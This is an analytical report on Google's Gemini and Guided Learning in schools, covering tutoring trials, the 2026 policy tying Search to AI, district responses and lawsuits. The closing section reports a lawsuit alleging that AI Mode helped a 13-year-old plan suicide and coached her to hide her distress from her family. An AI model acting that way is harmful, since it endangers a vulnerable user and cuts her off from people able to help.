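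*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the clearest experiment on this difference, conducted in a Turkish high school in 2023, before Guided Learning existed. The researchers divided nearly a thousand mathematics students into three groups. One practiced with ordinary course materials. Another also had a chatbot much like standard ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to give hints instead of answers and supplied it with the solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

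All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

These differences are relative, so a grade of 50 lowered by 17 percent would be about 41.5, not 33. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice work, so a school that looked only at homework would have judged it a success, but it left students less able to do the mathematics alone.

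The tutoring version largely prevented the harm, which supports Google's decision to build a mode that withholds answers. But this version did not raise exam grades, even though practice grades more than doubled. A school has little reason to teach mathematics with a chatbot that prevents harm but doesn't help students learn.

OECD analysts also concluded that better short-term performance doesn't automatically mean lasting learning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. The article also reports comparable results from studies in Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands.

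The Star describes a much larger study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June 2026. Students who used AI spent less time on homework and scored higher on it, but did significantly worse in exams. This pattern resembles the Turkish one, though the article doesn't explain how the researchers separated the effect of AI from other differences between students.

### Google's tutoring trial in UK schools

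Google and the online mathematics company Eedi tested LearnLM in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The 165 students were aged 13 to 15 and already used Eedi's platform in class for an hour a week. The results appear in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a prewritten hint whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong. The other 74 got a live chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor checking its messages. The students couldn't tell which kind of tutor they had.

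The platform gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding that usually leads to that answer. It also gave instructions to write a short reply that would guide the student without revealing the solution. A tutor then approved, edited or replaced every message before the student saw it.

| Students who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM checked by a tutor |
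|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors attracted attention, but the researchers' 95 percent range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the result doesn't establish that LearnLM teaches better than a person. The 10-point lead over prewritten hints is much more certain.

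The tutors' corrections help show what might happen if students used LearnLM without supervision. Tutors approved about three quarters of its 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pace was a bigger problem than accuracy. It was the most common reason for editing a message, at 44 percent of cases, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described LearnLM pressing a child to explain a correct answer when the child just wanted to move on.

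A supervising tutor could end the questions at that point, but a student alone with Guided Learning can switch to the ordinary chatbot and get the next answer immediately. Besides catching errors, the tutors may have kept students willing to work with an AI tutor that wouldn't tell them the answer.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Because students could get LearnLM in one session and a person in the next, the trial couldn't measure the effect of using AI for months. Tutors also reported learning new questions from LearnLM. They may have used these when working alone, which would have made the two kinds of tutoring more alike. Mathematics also suits this approach better than an essay about a novel would, because mathematics questions have definite answers and predictable mistakes.

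### The Sierra Leone trial and Google's claim of learning gains

Google's main evidence for Guided Learning comes from Sierra Leone. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) that students had gained "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress" in an eight-week trial. The details are in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a technical report by the LearnLM Team and Fab AI, an organization that works on AI for education.

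The trial included 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8, aged 13 or older, at 12 government-supported schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons, and the rest continued as usual. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a more favorable measure afterward. A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics tests before and after the trial.

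Teachers planned each lesson, wrote the first prompts and introduced the topic. Students then worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, while the teacher walked around the room. The class finished by discussing what it had learned. The researchers had locked the students' accounts to Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to ordinary Gemini for a quick answer.

Classes with Guided Learning improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60 percent of it. This is a substantial effect for about 15 hours of lessons, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent range runs from 0.027, almost no gain, to 0.488, nearly twice the reported gain.

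Google's conversion into years makes the effect sound larger than it would be in an American school. The conversion uses typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where the figures imply that students gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The same gain represents less time where students normally learn more in a year, so the percentile is a better guide for American readers.

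The trial also can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything that came with it. The Guided Learning classes had tablets or computers, structured lessons and work in pairs, and each school had a staff member to fix technical problems. Teachers in both groups attended the same training, which rules out training as an explanation for the results, but the trial didn't include classes that had the devices and the new lesson format without Gemini. The researchers say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

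Students who started with better mathematics skills gained more, so a tool that raises the average can still widen the gap between students in the same class. The effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation by which a student was ahead at the start. The researchers called this the opposite of their ambition, and suspected that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation held other students back.

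Google also analyzed the conversations and found that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in about 2 percent. Another Gemini model classified the messages, so these figures depend partly on how accurately it did so. They are still very different from what Common Sense Media's testers saw when they asked Guided Learning to complete homework, most likely because the testers were trying to get finished work, while the students in Sierra Leone had a lesson to follow and a teacher nearby.

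### Which results apply to the Classroom tab

None of these trials tested the Classroom tab, and all of them ended before students under 18 could open it. The table compares the conditions.

| | Students | Adult's role | Could students get direct answers from the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | High school | Teacher present, chats unchecked | Yes |
| Turkey, tutoring chatbot | High school | Teacher present, chats unchecked | The AI had instructions to give hints |
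| UK | Aged 13 to 15 | Tutor checked every message | The AI had instructions not to reveal them |
| Sierra Leone | Aged 13 and over | Teacher planned and led the lesson | Rarely, with accounts locked to Guided Learning |
| Classroom tab in August | All ages | None required | Yes |

A ninth grader who opened the tab at home in August to finish a problem set was most like the Turkish students who had the ordinary chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because models have improved greatly since 2023, and better explanations could help a student who reads them. But more capable models also complete homework more reliably, so copying has become more tempting.

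The tab's flashcards and practice quizzes should be judged separately, because a student who answers a quiz from memory is doing the work, even though Gemini wrote the questions. The trials tested help with problems, so they don't show whether quizzes made from a teacher's own materials improve results. Self-testing may be the most promising use of the tab, and it doesn't require students to resist asking for answers.

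The UK and Sierra Leone results apply best to schools that use Guided Learning in lessons run by a teacher. Elharrar's presentation describes Guided Learning as one of three "teacher-led" tools for Classroom, which fits how Google tested it. Students could use the August tab without Guided Learning or a teacher. Google has since promised to make Guided Learning the standard mode in Classroom, which would bring the product closer to what it tested, but schools would still have to provide the lesson plan and the teacher.

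Even a school that copied the Sierra Leone lessons might not have had the same model. Students there used Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro, which Google's launch guide for 2025 restricted to adults on school accounts.

These trials offer almost no guidance on children under 13. The PISA students were 15, and the youngest students in either Google trial were 13. The researchers in Sierra Leone kept younger children away from Gemini and planned to move them to other classes during the lessons. Yet Google had opened the Gemini app to school accounts of every age four months before that trial began. An eight-year-old who reads and types slowly may get little from a written exchange of questions, and may be less able than an older student to notice when an answer is wrong.

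Google's researchers acknowledged how little was known. In *AI and the Future of Learning* (November 2025), Gomes, Phillips and colleagues wrote for the company that AI presents "urgent challenges and unknowns". According to the Sierra Leone report of 15 May 2026, educators and policymakers "currently operate with very limited evidence" when they make decisions about AI. Six weeks later, Google published its plan to open the tab to all ages.

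More results should follow. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) is a trial in Indian junior schools, this time in science, registered on 27 August. Eedi has announced a 2026 trial in the United States with Imagine Learning, an American education company. The US trial could show whether the UK results hold in American classrooms, but a district deciding whether to leave the tab on would learn more from a simpler trial that compared similar classes with the tab on and off, then tested all students without it at the end of term.

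## November 2026: off by default, and no Search without AI

On 3 November 2026 Google agreed to leave its AI off for schoolchildren until their schools turn it on, as critics of the August change had wanted. It applied the same rule to Google Search, which it will offer to schools only with AI features included. A school that wants no AI will therefore have to do without Google Search.

### What Google announced

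Chris Phillips, who heads Google's education business, made the announcement in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). It combined new controls for schools with wider use of Guided Learning, which leads students through a problem with questions.

| Product | Plan for K-12 students | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Off until an administrator turns it on | Early 2027 |
| Gemini Notebook | Off until an administrator turns it on | Early 2027 |
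| Gemini in Classroom | Off until an administrator turns it on | Early 2027 |
| Google Search | Off until an administrator turns it on, then available only with AI features | Early 2027 |
| Guided Learning in Classroom | Worldwide, where the school has already turned on Gemini | November 2026 |
| Guided Learning in Search | Pilot in selected US schools | Later in November 2026 |

The 2027 date comes from The New York Times. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google itself promised only to give schools the details in the coming months. Until the change takes effect, the August defaults apply, so a district that has never chosen a setting for the Classroom tab may still have it on.

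Google says access will be "entirely off" until administrators "explicitly" turn it on, but this wording doesn't make clear whether a district that deliberately turned on the Gemini app in 2025 will have to do so again. It is also unclear what will formally change for Search, which Google already lists among the additional services that are off by default in K-12 schools.

In August, students whose district missed the notice could find a chatbot beside their homework. From 2027, a district that does nothing could instead leave its students without Google Search, probably in the middle of the school year. Even districts that turn on Gemini could make this mistake, because Search has to be turned on separately. An administrator can fix it quickly, and teachers will probably report it the first time a class tries to look something up.

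*How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026), an analysis by a veteran promoter of classroom technology, reports that Google is also adding Guided Learning to Classroom assignments. In Search, Google promised that AI Mode and AI Overviews would take students through problems step by step so that they "don't get quick answers to schoolwork". In July, AI Mode had completed every assignment that Common Sense Media's testers gave it. The pilot may show whether the guided version withholds quick answers, and whether students can leave it as easily as they could in the Gemini app.

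To support the expansion, Google cited the Sierra Leone trial and early results from the University of Tokyo, where more than 300 students studied statistics for half a day. According to Rojas, students with standard online resources improved their test scores by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. The Tokyo trial suggests a modest benefit for university students but doesn't show what a ten-year-old would learn from Google Search.

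### Search without the Gemini app

Some reports on the first day made the rule sound stricter than it was. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), an Associated Press story from that afternoon, reported that students would lose Search unless their school opted in to AI tools, and named Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* gave "Classroom and Notebook" as examples of tools that schools had to enable. An administrator could have concluded that schools had to give children a chatbot to keep Search.

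By the evening, the Associated Press had updated its story. In *Google will cut off search access for students*, Ortutay (2026) explained that schools would be able to turn each tool on or off individually. A school can therefore have Search without the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or the Classroom tab, but not without Search's own AI features.

The updated story still contained one overly broad claim, that schools can't turn off AI altogether if they want to use Google products. Ross points out that schools that refuse AI will keep Google Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) also simplifies by describing several switches as one "on/off" switch.

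Al Landes, a technology writer quoted in Tsai's *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (2026), says schools that turn on Search will have a choice of two versions. One resembles the public version, with AI Overviews and AI chat, and the other uses Guided Learning. Ross describes the same two options but advises schools to confirm them before making plans. It isn't clear how much of an AI Overview students would still see in the guided version.

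If those options are correct, a school can turn the Gemini app on or off, turn Gemini Notebook on or off, and either turn Search off or choose one of two versions. That makes twelve combinations, not counting its choice about the Classroom tab. The table shows the main ones.

| What the school turns on | Gemini tools the student sees | What happens in Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | A message that Search isn't available |
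| Search, guided version | None | Search results, with AI that leads students through problems |
| Search, standard version | None | Search results, AI Overviews and AI chat |
| Gemini app only | The chatbot | A message that Search isn't available |
| Gemini Notebook only | Gemini Notebook | A message that Search isn't available |
| Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the tab | All three | A message that Search isn't available |
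| Everything | All three | Search results, with the AI features of the version the school chose |

Google offers no option for ordinary search results without AI. Even the guided version of Search uses generative AI. New York City needs an AI-free option under its moratorium for students through eighth grade.

McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that Phillips told The New York Times students without Search would see "a message from their school". Students may think the school alone decided to block Search, although Google decided not to offer a version without AI.

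The rule covers only accounts that schools manage. A student with a personal account on a home computer can still use Google Search, including its AI.

### Can Google separate Search from its AI?

Phillips justified the rule by telling the Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Ross accepts that this is why Google bundles them, but not that it proves Google couldn't offer Search without generated text.

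Google already provides something close to that. It offers AI Overviews to under-18 school accounts only in some countries, which implies that students elsewhere use Search without them. Common Sense Media found in its July tests that where Google does offer them, they don't appear for every search. Google also withholds a few experimental Search features from younger users, so it can vary what people see by age.

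Google has also separated Search from AI for websites. In June 2026 the UK's competition regulator required it to let websites keep their pages out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that those pages still appear and rank normally in conventional results. But people searching can still see AI answers when a website opts out, because Google can write them from other websites, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. The opt-out shows that Google can rank a page without using it in a summary, but a school would need a setting that removes the summary itself.

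"Deeply integrated" is easier to defend if Google means all the machine learning in Search, including the systems that interpret a question and rank the results, because Search would be much worse without them. But New York objects to generative AI, and its students could do without a written summary while Google's older systems continued to rank the links. A Hacker News user quoted by Tsai complained of similar bundling in Gmail, where people can't turn off generative AI without also losing an older feature that sorts their mail.

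### How schools hide AI Overviews

Schools had begun removing AI answers on their own before November. Fairfax County had its browser plug-in, and early in 2026 Jim Tyler, technology director of Niles Community Schools in Michigan, published a similar free extension for Google's Chrome browser. The extension, Hide AI Overview, removes AI summaries and AI Mode but leaves the ordinary results. Rubin could not establish whether any schools use it.

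An extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. A search results page is made up of blocks, each labelled in the page's code. An extension like this typically looks for the block that contains the AI Overview and hides it.

For example, a student who searches for "mitochondria" first gets an AI Overview with a diagram and a list of what mitochondria do, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica (Altavena, 2026, *A big fight over a little box of text*). With the extension, the student would see the ordinary links first and have to open one. Google may still generate the summary and send it to the laptop, where the extension hides it.

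Google chooses the labels in the page's code and can change them at any time. If it renames the AI Overview's block, an extension that searches for the old name will stop hiding the summary until somebody updates the extension. A programmer could write a broader rule that hides whatever appears above the first link, but it might also hide something important, such as a suicide hotline. The instructions for the Niles extension warn that Google changes its search page frequently and explain how to find the problem when it does.

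The instructions also explain how administrators can use Google's Admin console to install the extension across a district and stop students from turning it off. Google thus gives schools a way to install an extension that hides Google's AI, though it doesn't promise that the extension will work.

Web filters can block AI Mode by preventing its page from loading. AI Overviews are on the same page as the links, so a filter has to remove only part of that page to avoid blocking Search. Securly said on 4 November, the day after Google's announcement, that its filter now blocked both features. Tammy Wincup, its chief executive, told Rubin that the company had worked on AI filters for about two years.

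The Los Angeles school district, which already blocked AI sites with its Lightspeed filter, told Rubin that it had also disabled AI Overviews. It didn't say how, so it's unclear whether a smaller district could use the same method.

Hiding an AI Overview keeps students from copying its answer, but Google still receives the search and may still run it through an AI model. Hiding the overview may therefore satisfy a district worried about homework, but it does little to address concerns about students' data.

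These tools could let a school turn on Search in 2027 and then hide the AI, unless Google blocks them or its terms forbid it. The school would get ordinary results, but its staff or a filtering company would have to keep the tool working.

### What Google is willing to support

If Google offered Search without AI as a setting for schools, it would have to test that version, keep it working after each redesign and help schools when it failed. Tyler's extension comes with none of these obligations, so it doesn't prove that an official version would take little work.

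Yet Google is already making a special version of Search for schools. In Guided Learning, the AI has to recognize homework and respond with suitable questions, which is probably harder than leaving out a summary. This suggests that Google offers no AI-free version mainly by choice rather than because of a technical limit.

Google has defended the plan by saying it gives schools more control over how students use AI, which is largely true compared with the settings it offered in the summer. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reported at the time that schools couldn't disable the AI in Search without blocking Google entirely. They still can't under the new plan, but they also get a guided version, and Gemini is off by default.

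The claim is less convincing for districts that had found a way to keep Search while restricting AI. Landes writes that the new policy "eliminates that combination" for accounts managed by schools, and names New York and Los Angeles. This is true of the settings Google plans to offer, but whether students lose Search without AI depends on what happens to the filters and extensions.

Google replied to its critics on the day of the announcement, writing on X that "schools are in control". But Farrell (2026) noted in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* that the reply didn't address the complaint about losing Search.

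### Why Google might have tied them together

Google's stated reasons for the new controls are that it listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that it wants administrators to control how students use AI. These reasons explain why Gemini will be off by default, but not why a school can't have Search without AI. Google's only explanation for that is its claim about integration.

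Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade and left in 2022, has suggested a legal motive. Chegg, an online study company, and Penske Media, a publisher, had sued Google under competition law, arguing that AI Overviews harmed their businesses. Their argument depended on AI Overviews and Search being separate products. By Pizzo's account, the judge decided that the two were one integrated product and dismissed the cases. Pizzo told NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that an off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them.

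The lawsuits and their dismissal are documented, but the link to schools is conjecture. Google won the dismissals about a month before its announcement, which fits the theory. Antitrust experts consulted by NPR were not entirely convinced but didn't rule the theory out, and Google didn't answer NPR's questions about it. One weakness is that Google already provides Search without AI Overviews in some circumstances, so refusing schools a switch wouldn't remove all the evidence that the two can be separated. But a switch that customers could use at will would give publishers much clearer evidence in court.

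Other critics suspect a commercial motive. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes a critic of educational technology who said Google was trying to "force people to use AI". Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks Google is trying to develop "lifetime brand loyalty". Google's 2020 internal slide about winning customers' loyalty early gives Golin's view some support, but it predates Gemini and contains nothing about this decision.

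The commercial theory also explains only part of the plan. A company that only wanted as many children as possible to use its chatbot would have kept the August default. Google dropped that default for Gemini but kept AI in Search, the product schools would find hardest to give up, so schools have a strong reason to accept AI at least there.

According to Rubin, some nonprofit groups that advocate responsible use of technology in schools are less suspicious of Google's motives. They think the company finally gave districts the off switch they had asked for and then explained it badly. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google for almost two decades, also told NPR that the company had bungled its message. The confusion on the first day supports this view. Better wording would have reassured schools that thought they had to accept the Gemini app, but it wouldn't have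 given New York's younger students Search without AI.

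## The response since November 2026

By mid-November, New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were all considering dropping Google Search, according to a New York Times report cited by Rubin. After Google's new rule takes effect in early 2027, another search engine would let their students search the web without the AI that Google insists on including. At the start of December, KSL's *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*, an Associated Press story, still described schools as considering other providers, so the largest districts had apparently not decided. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had built its own plug-in to hide AI answers, told Rubin only that it was reviewing Google's changes.

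### Los Angeles turns off the summaries

Los Angeles has turned off the AI summaries in Google Search on school-issued student devices, having already disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that the district blocks the summaries with a third-party app. KSL dates the block to November, while Merod suggests it followed the September restrictions. KSL also calls Los Angeles the largest district to "sideline the company", which is too strong, since students can still get Google's ordinary search results and staff still have the AI.

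The school board's AI committee discussed Google's plan on 13 November. Kelly Gonez, the committee's chair, called the plan a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. She did not think it was a coincidence that a technology company had told the country's two largest districts they must accept AI after they had restricted it.

Apart from its timing, Google's plan doesn't look like retaliation for those restrictions, which came two months before the announcement. Google also turned Gemini off by default, as critics had asked.

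Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the committee in November that Google was embedding AI more deeply in its education products. The audience applauded when he added that the district didn't have to stay with Google if the changes conflicted with its priorities.

New York and Los Angeles together have about 1.3 million students, less than 4 percent of the roughly 35 million American children who use Google's products for school. The 35 million figure comes from the parents' lawsuit, as reported in *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026). Losing the two districts' searches could do Google little harm, but it might worry more that smaller districts would copy them once a large one had shown that another search engine works.

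### What leaving Google Search would involve

A district can replace Google Search and keep its Chromebooks, Google Classroom and Google Docs. On a managed Chromebook, the administrator can choose which search engine the address bar uses. If the district picks DuckDuckGo, a student who types "causes of the Dust Bowl" into the bar gets DuckDuckGo's results.

DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google by promising more privacy, began promoting itself to schools within two days of the announcement. Its founder, Gabriel Weinberg, published instructions for changing a school's default search engine and offered the company's help, according to 650 KENI's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026).

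The standard version of DuckDuckGo also has AI features, but people can turn them off. The company runs a separate no-AI address where it says it has removed those features, though AI-generated pictures are only "filtered out of image results by default". A school that wanted no AI would need to use that address and block the standard one, because students could otherwise switch to the version with AI.

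Microsoft's Bing, the best-known alternative, also puts AI-written answers in its results. DuckDuckGo gets many of its ordinary links from Bing, so teachers would need to check whether it finds what their classes need. For younger children, a school could use library databases instead of a general search engine, as Common Sense Media advised in July.

Changing the address bar doesn't stop a student from visiting Google's own site. Before the November plan, turning off Google Search in the Admin console didn't either. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, people whose administrator had turned the service off could still search much as if they had signed out, and could still see AI Overviews. From 2027, Google plans to show students a message that Search isn't available. Until then, a district that wants to keep students off Google has to block its search pages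 with a web filter.

The administrator would also have to replace SafeSearch, which doesn't work on other companies' sites. DuckDuckGo has its own filter for explicit results, but the district would need to prevent students from turning it off. A large IT department could easily do this, while a district's only technician would have to fit it around other work, though it might still take less time than maintaining an extension that hides AI Overviews.

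Public interest in AI-free search was growing before schools became involved. TechRepublic's *DuckDuckGo Makes AI-Free Search Easier To Set as Default* reports that visits to DuckDuckGo's no-AI address rose by an average of 22.7 percent week over week in late May. It also says that this was not a mass migration from Google. The figures don't show how well the service would suit a school.

### Is Google abusing a monopoly?

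On the day of the announcement, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of trying to "use its monopoly power to force ...". DuckDuckGo's chief public affairs officer, Kamyl Bazbaz, also called the plan monopolistic, though his company would gain if schools left Google.

Their complaint resembles what competition law calls tying, which means refusing to supply one product unless the customer also takes another. Many bundles are legal. Under the US Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Jefferson Parish Hospital District v. Hyde*, someone challenging a tie generally has to prove three things:

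1. The seller is bundling two separate products.
2. It has enough power in the market for the first product to force customers to take the second.
3. The arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product.

Google's critics have the most support on market power. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general internet search. Google has appealed. The judge treated search as a market that a company could monopolize even though people use Google Search for free, so giving Gemini to schools for free is not a complete defense.

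But that case was about Google's payments to Apple and other companies to make Google the default search engine on their products. Mehta's 2025 order restricts such contracts, including those for distributing the Gemini app, and makes Google share some search data with competitors. It doesn't require Google to offer schools a version of Search without AI.

The ruling is also an imperfect guide to schools. Defaults are powerful partly because few people change them, but in a school one administrator can change the default for thousands of students. Google's hold on schools is probably stronger in products that are harder to replace. KSL reports that about 80 percent of US classrooms use Chromebooks, and Google has not required schools to accept AI in order to use them.

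Proving that Search and its AI are separate products would be harder. Courts ask whether customers want one without the other, and school districts that install filters to remove AI Overviews plainly want Search without the AI. But according to Tracy Pizzo, the judge in the Chegg and Penske Media cases treated the two as one product. Courts can also be cautious about separating parts of a program. In 2001, a federal appeals court decided in a case about Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows that judges should weigh the benefits of such integration before condemning it.

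The third requirement poses another problem. Under *Jefferson Parish*, competitors lose nothing when a seller forces customers to take something they wouldn't have bought from anyone. New York doesn't want generative AI from any company for most students through eighth grade. Giving it to them anyway might be bad for the children, but it wouldn't take those students from another AI company.

A group of Democrats in Congress argued in a letter to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that Google is using Search to overtake competitors that sell AI tutoring. If Google's free tutor comes with Search, schools have less reason to pay for another. New York's high schools are a plausible example, because they are trying five AI products, none of which is Gemini.

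The letter's accusation that Google is forcing Guided Learning into Classroom is less accurate, because Guided Learning is available there only if the school has turned on Gemini. The accusation is more accurate about Search.

Mamdani has good grounds for calling Google a search monopolist, but a tying case would be hard to win. He doesn't need to win one to put pressure on Google, because New York can switch its students to another search engine.

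### Senator Markey's letter and calls for an investigation

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 9 November, demanding that the company reverse its policy. He argued that the policy left schools to choose between accepting potentially harmful technology and losing an important research tool. He asked for an answer by 30 November. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026), a Bloomberg story published two days after the deadline, covers the criticism from Congress but doesn't mention a reply to Markey.

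Markey also accused Google of pushing chatbots onto children whether or not their schools think the technology is safe. That overstates the plan as a whole, because schools will be able to keep the Gemini app off, but it is a fairer description of Search.

Some reports still blurred this distinction. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* described Search as depending on access to apps such as Google Classroom, although schools can have those apps without any AI. Students, teachers and parents protested across the street from a Google office in Chicago on 11 November. According to a photo caption in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026), they opposed a rule that schools must enable features "like AI Overview and Gemini" to keep Search. The rule does cover AI Overview, but it doesn't cover Gemini if that name refers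 to the chatbot.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, published their letter, signed by dozens of lawmakers, on 1 December. On the same day Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators that the agency was taking Google's use of AI in schools "very, very seriously", according to Claims Journal. He wouldn't say whether it had opened an investigation.

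The FTC has acted against Google over children before. In 2019 the company paid $170 million to federal and state regulators because YouTube had illegally collected personal information from children under 13. The case gives the agency experience with Google and children, but because it concerned data, it is not a precedent for making Google separate Search from AI.

### Did Google only explain it badly?

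Tammy Wincup of the filtering company Securly largely agrees with the nonprofit groups that think Google gave districts the off switch they wanted but explained it poorly. She told Rubin that she saw the policy as a response to districts that wanted a choice, and that the size of the backlash surprised her. She said schools had spent decades "having to hack all of these pieces" to make them suitable for students.

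This is a good description of what Google did with Gemini. But Wincup's company sells schools a filter that blocks AI Overviews, a feature they wouldn't need if Google let them turn off the summaries themselves. The dispute over Search exists because Google doesn't offer that setting, and an explanation wouldn't change that.

Patricia Burch, a professor of education at the University of Southern California, thinks the argument over switches comes too late. She told Rubin that the important decisions about safety and data are made when a company designs a product and when a district negotiates its contract. Her point applies to large districts more than to small ones, many of which click to accept Google's standard terms.

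### The parents' lawsuit

Eight parents sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI unit DeepMind on 1 December in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are suing for themselves and for 11 children in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana, according to Faisal. They also want to represent other American students and parents in a class action.

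The parents' main request is for the court to order Google to "eliminate" access to Gemini in its education products, which in the complaint include Chromebooks, the Chrome browser and Search as well as classroom software. The 146-page complaint also lists 11 alternatives in case the court refuses. Claims Journal summarizes these as letting schools and parents control whether students use AI. The parents aren't asking for money. The table compares the main request and some of the alternatives with Google's plan.

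| What the parents want | What Google plans for early 2027 |
|---|---|
| No Gemini in any of its education products | Schools decide whether to turn on Gemini |
| Gemini off by default on school accounts | The same |
| Verifiable parental consent before anyone turns Gemini on | The school's decision is enough |
| A way for schools to turn off the AI in Search | None |
| Search without having to accept AI | Not offered |

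Google has already promised one of these alternatives. The last two would give New York and Los Angeles what they want without affecting schools that like Gemini.

The main request is much broader. It would take Gemini away from districts that deliberately chose it and teachers who use it to plan lessons, unless the court made an exception for them. The request is also hard to reconcile with the argument that schools should decide for themselves. Requiring parental consent would let each family decide, but could leave a teacher with a class in which only half the students had Gemini.

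The parents argue in their complaint that Google has built its AI so deeply into its products that schools can't reliably turn it off. This is an exaggeration for the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and the Classroom tab, which each have their own switch, though a student may still reach Google's AI another way. The claim is more accurate for Search. Google says it can't offer an off switch because of this integration, which the parents consider a defect.

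### The legal claims

The complaint makes ten claims. Faisal names several, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence, invasion of privacy and, for Texas students, a claim under the state's deceptive trade practices law. None is a competition claim, although Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that filed the suit, accuses Google of using a monopoly to coerce schools. The court may therefore never have to decide whether Google is illegally tying AI to Search.

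The most unusual claim uses Section 1983, a civil rights law that lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court has recognized since the 1920s that parents have a constitutional right to direct their children's upbringing. But Section 1983 applies only to people and organizations that act with the authority of a state, and Google is a private company. The parents could point out that Google's contract makes it a "school official" for handling student records, but courts usually require more than a contract with a public body. Courts have also often refused to let parents use this right to control what a public school teaches.

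Another claim relies on California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The parents allege that Gemini has encouraged children to replace human relationships with artificial ones. Common Sense Media's January tests could help either side, because Gemini consistently denied being a friend but its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

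On privacy, Google will probably repeat a defense it used in an earlier class action over data collected through Chromebooks and Workspace for Education. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025) reports that Google said it didn't need parents' consent because the schools had consented. Even if the court agrees, this defense wouldn't address the claim that Gemini's design is unsafe.

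The November plan may be a better defense for Google. Plaintiffs seeking a court order rather than money must show that they are likely to be harmed in the future, not just that they were harmed before. Google can argue that, from 2027, no child will get Gemini unless a school chooses it. That argument is much weaker for a child whose school keeps Search, because Search includes the AI.

One of the parents, who asked Claims Journal not to name her, had tried to keep her son away from screens but eventually bought a Chromebook so that he could do his homework. Now she tries to stop him from using AI to do it, and worries about what constant checking will do to their relationship. A court order covering school accounts might not solve this problem, because a child could still open a chatbot on a personal account.

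### A separate case about AI Mode

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a lawsuit filed on 4 November, alleges that a 13-year-old girl began using AI Mode heavily on a school-issued Chromebook in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March. The complaint alleges that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family, and that it did not alert them or her school.

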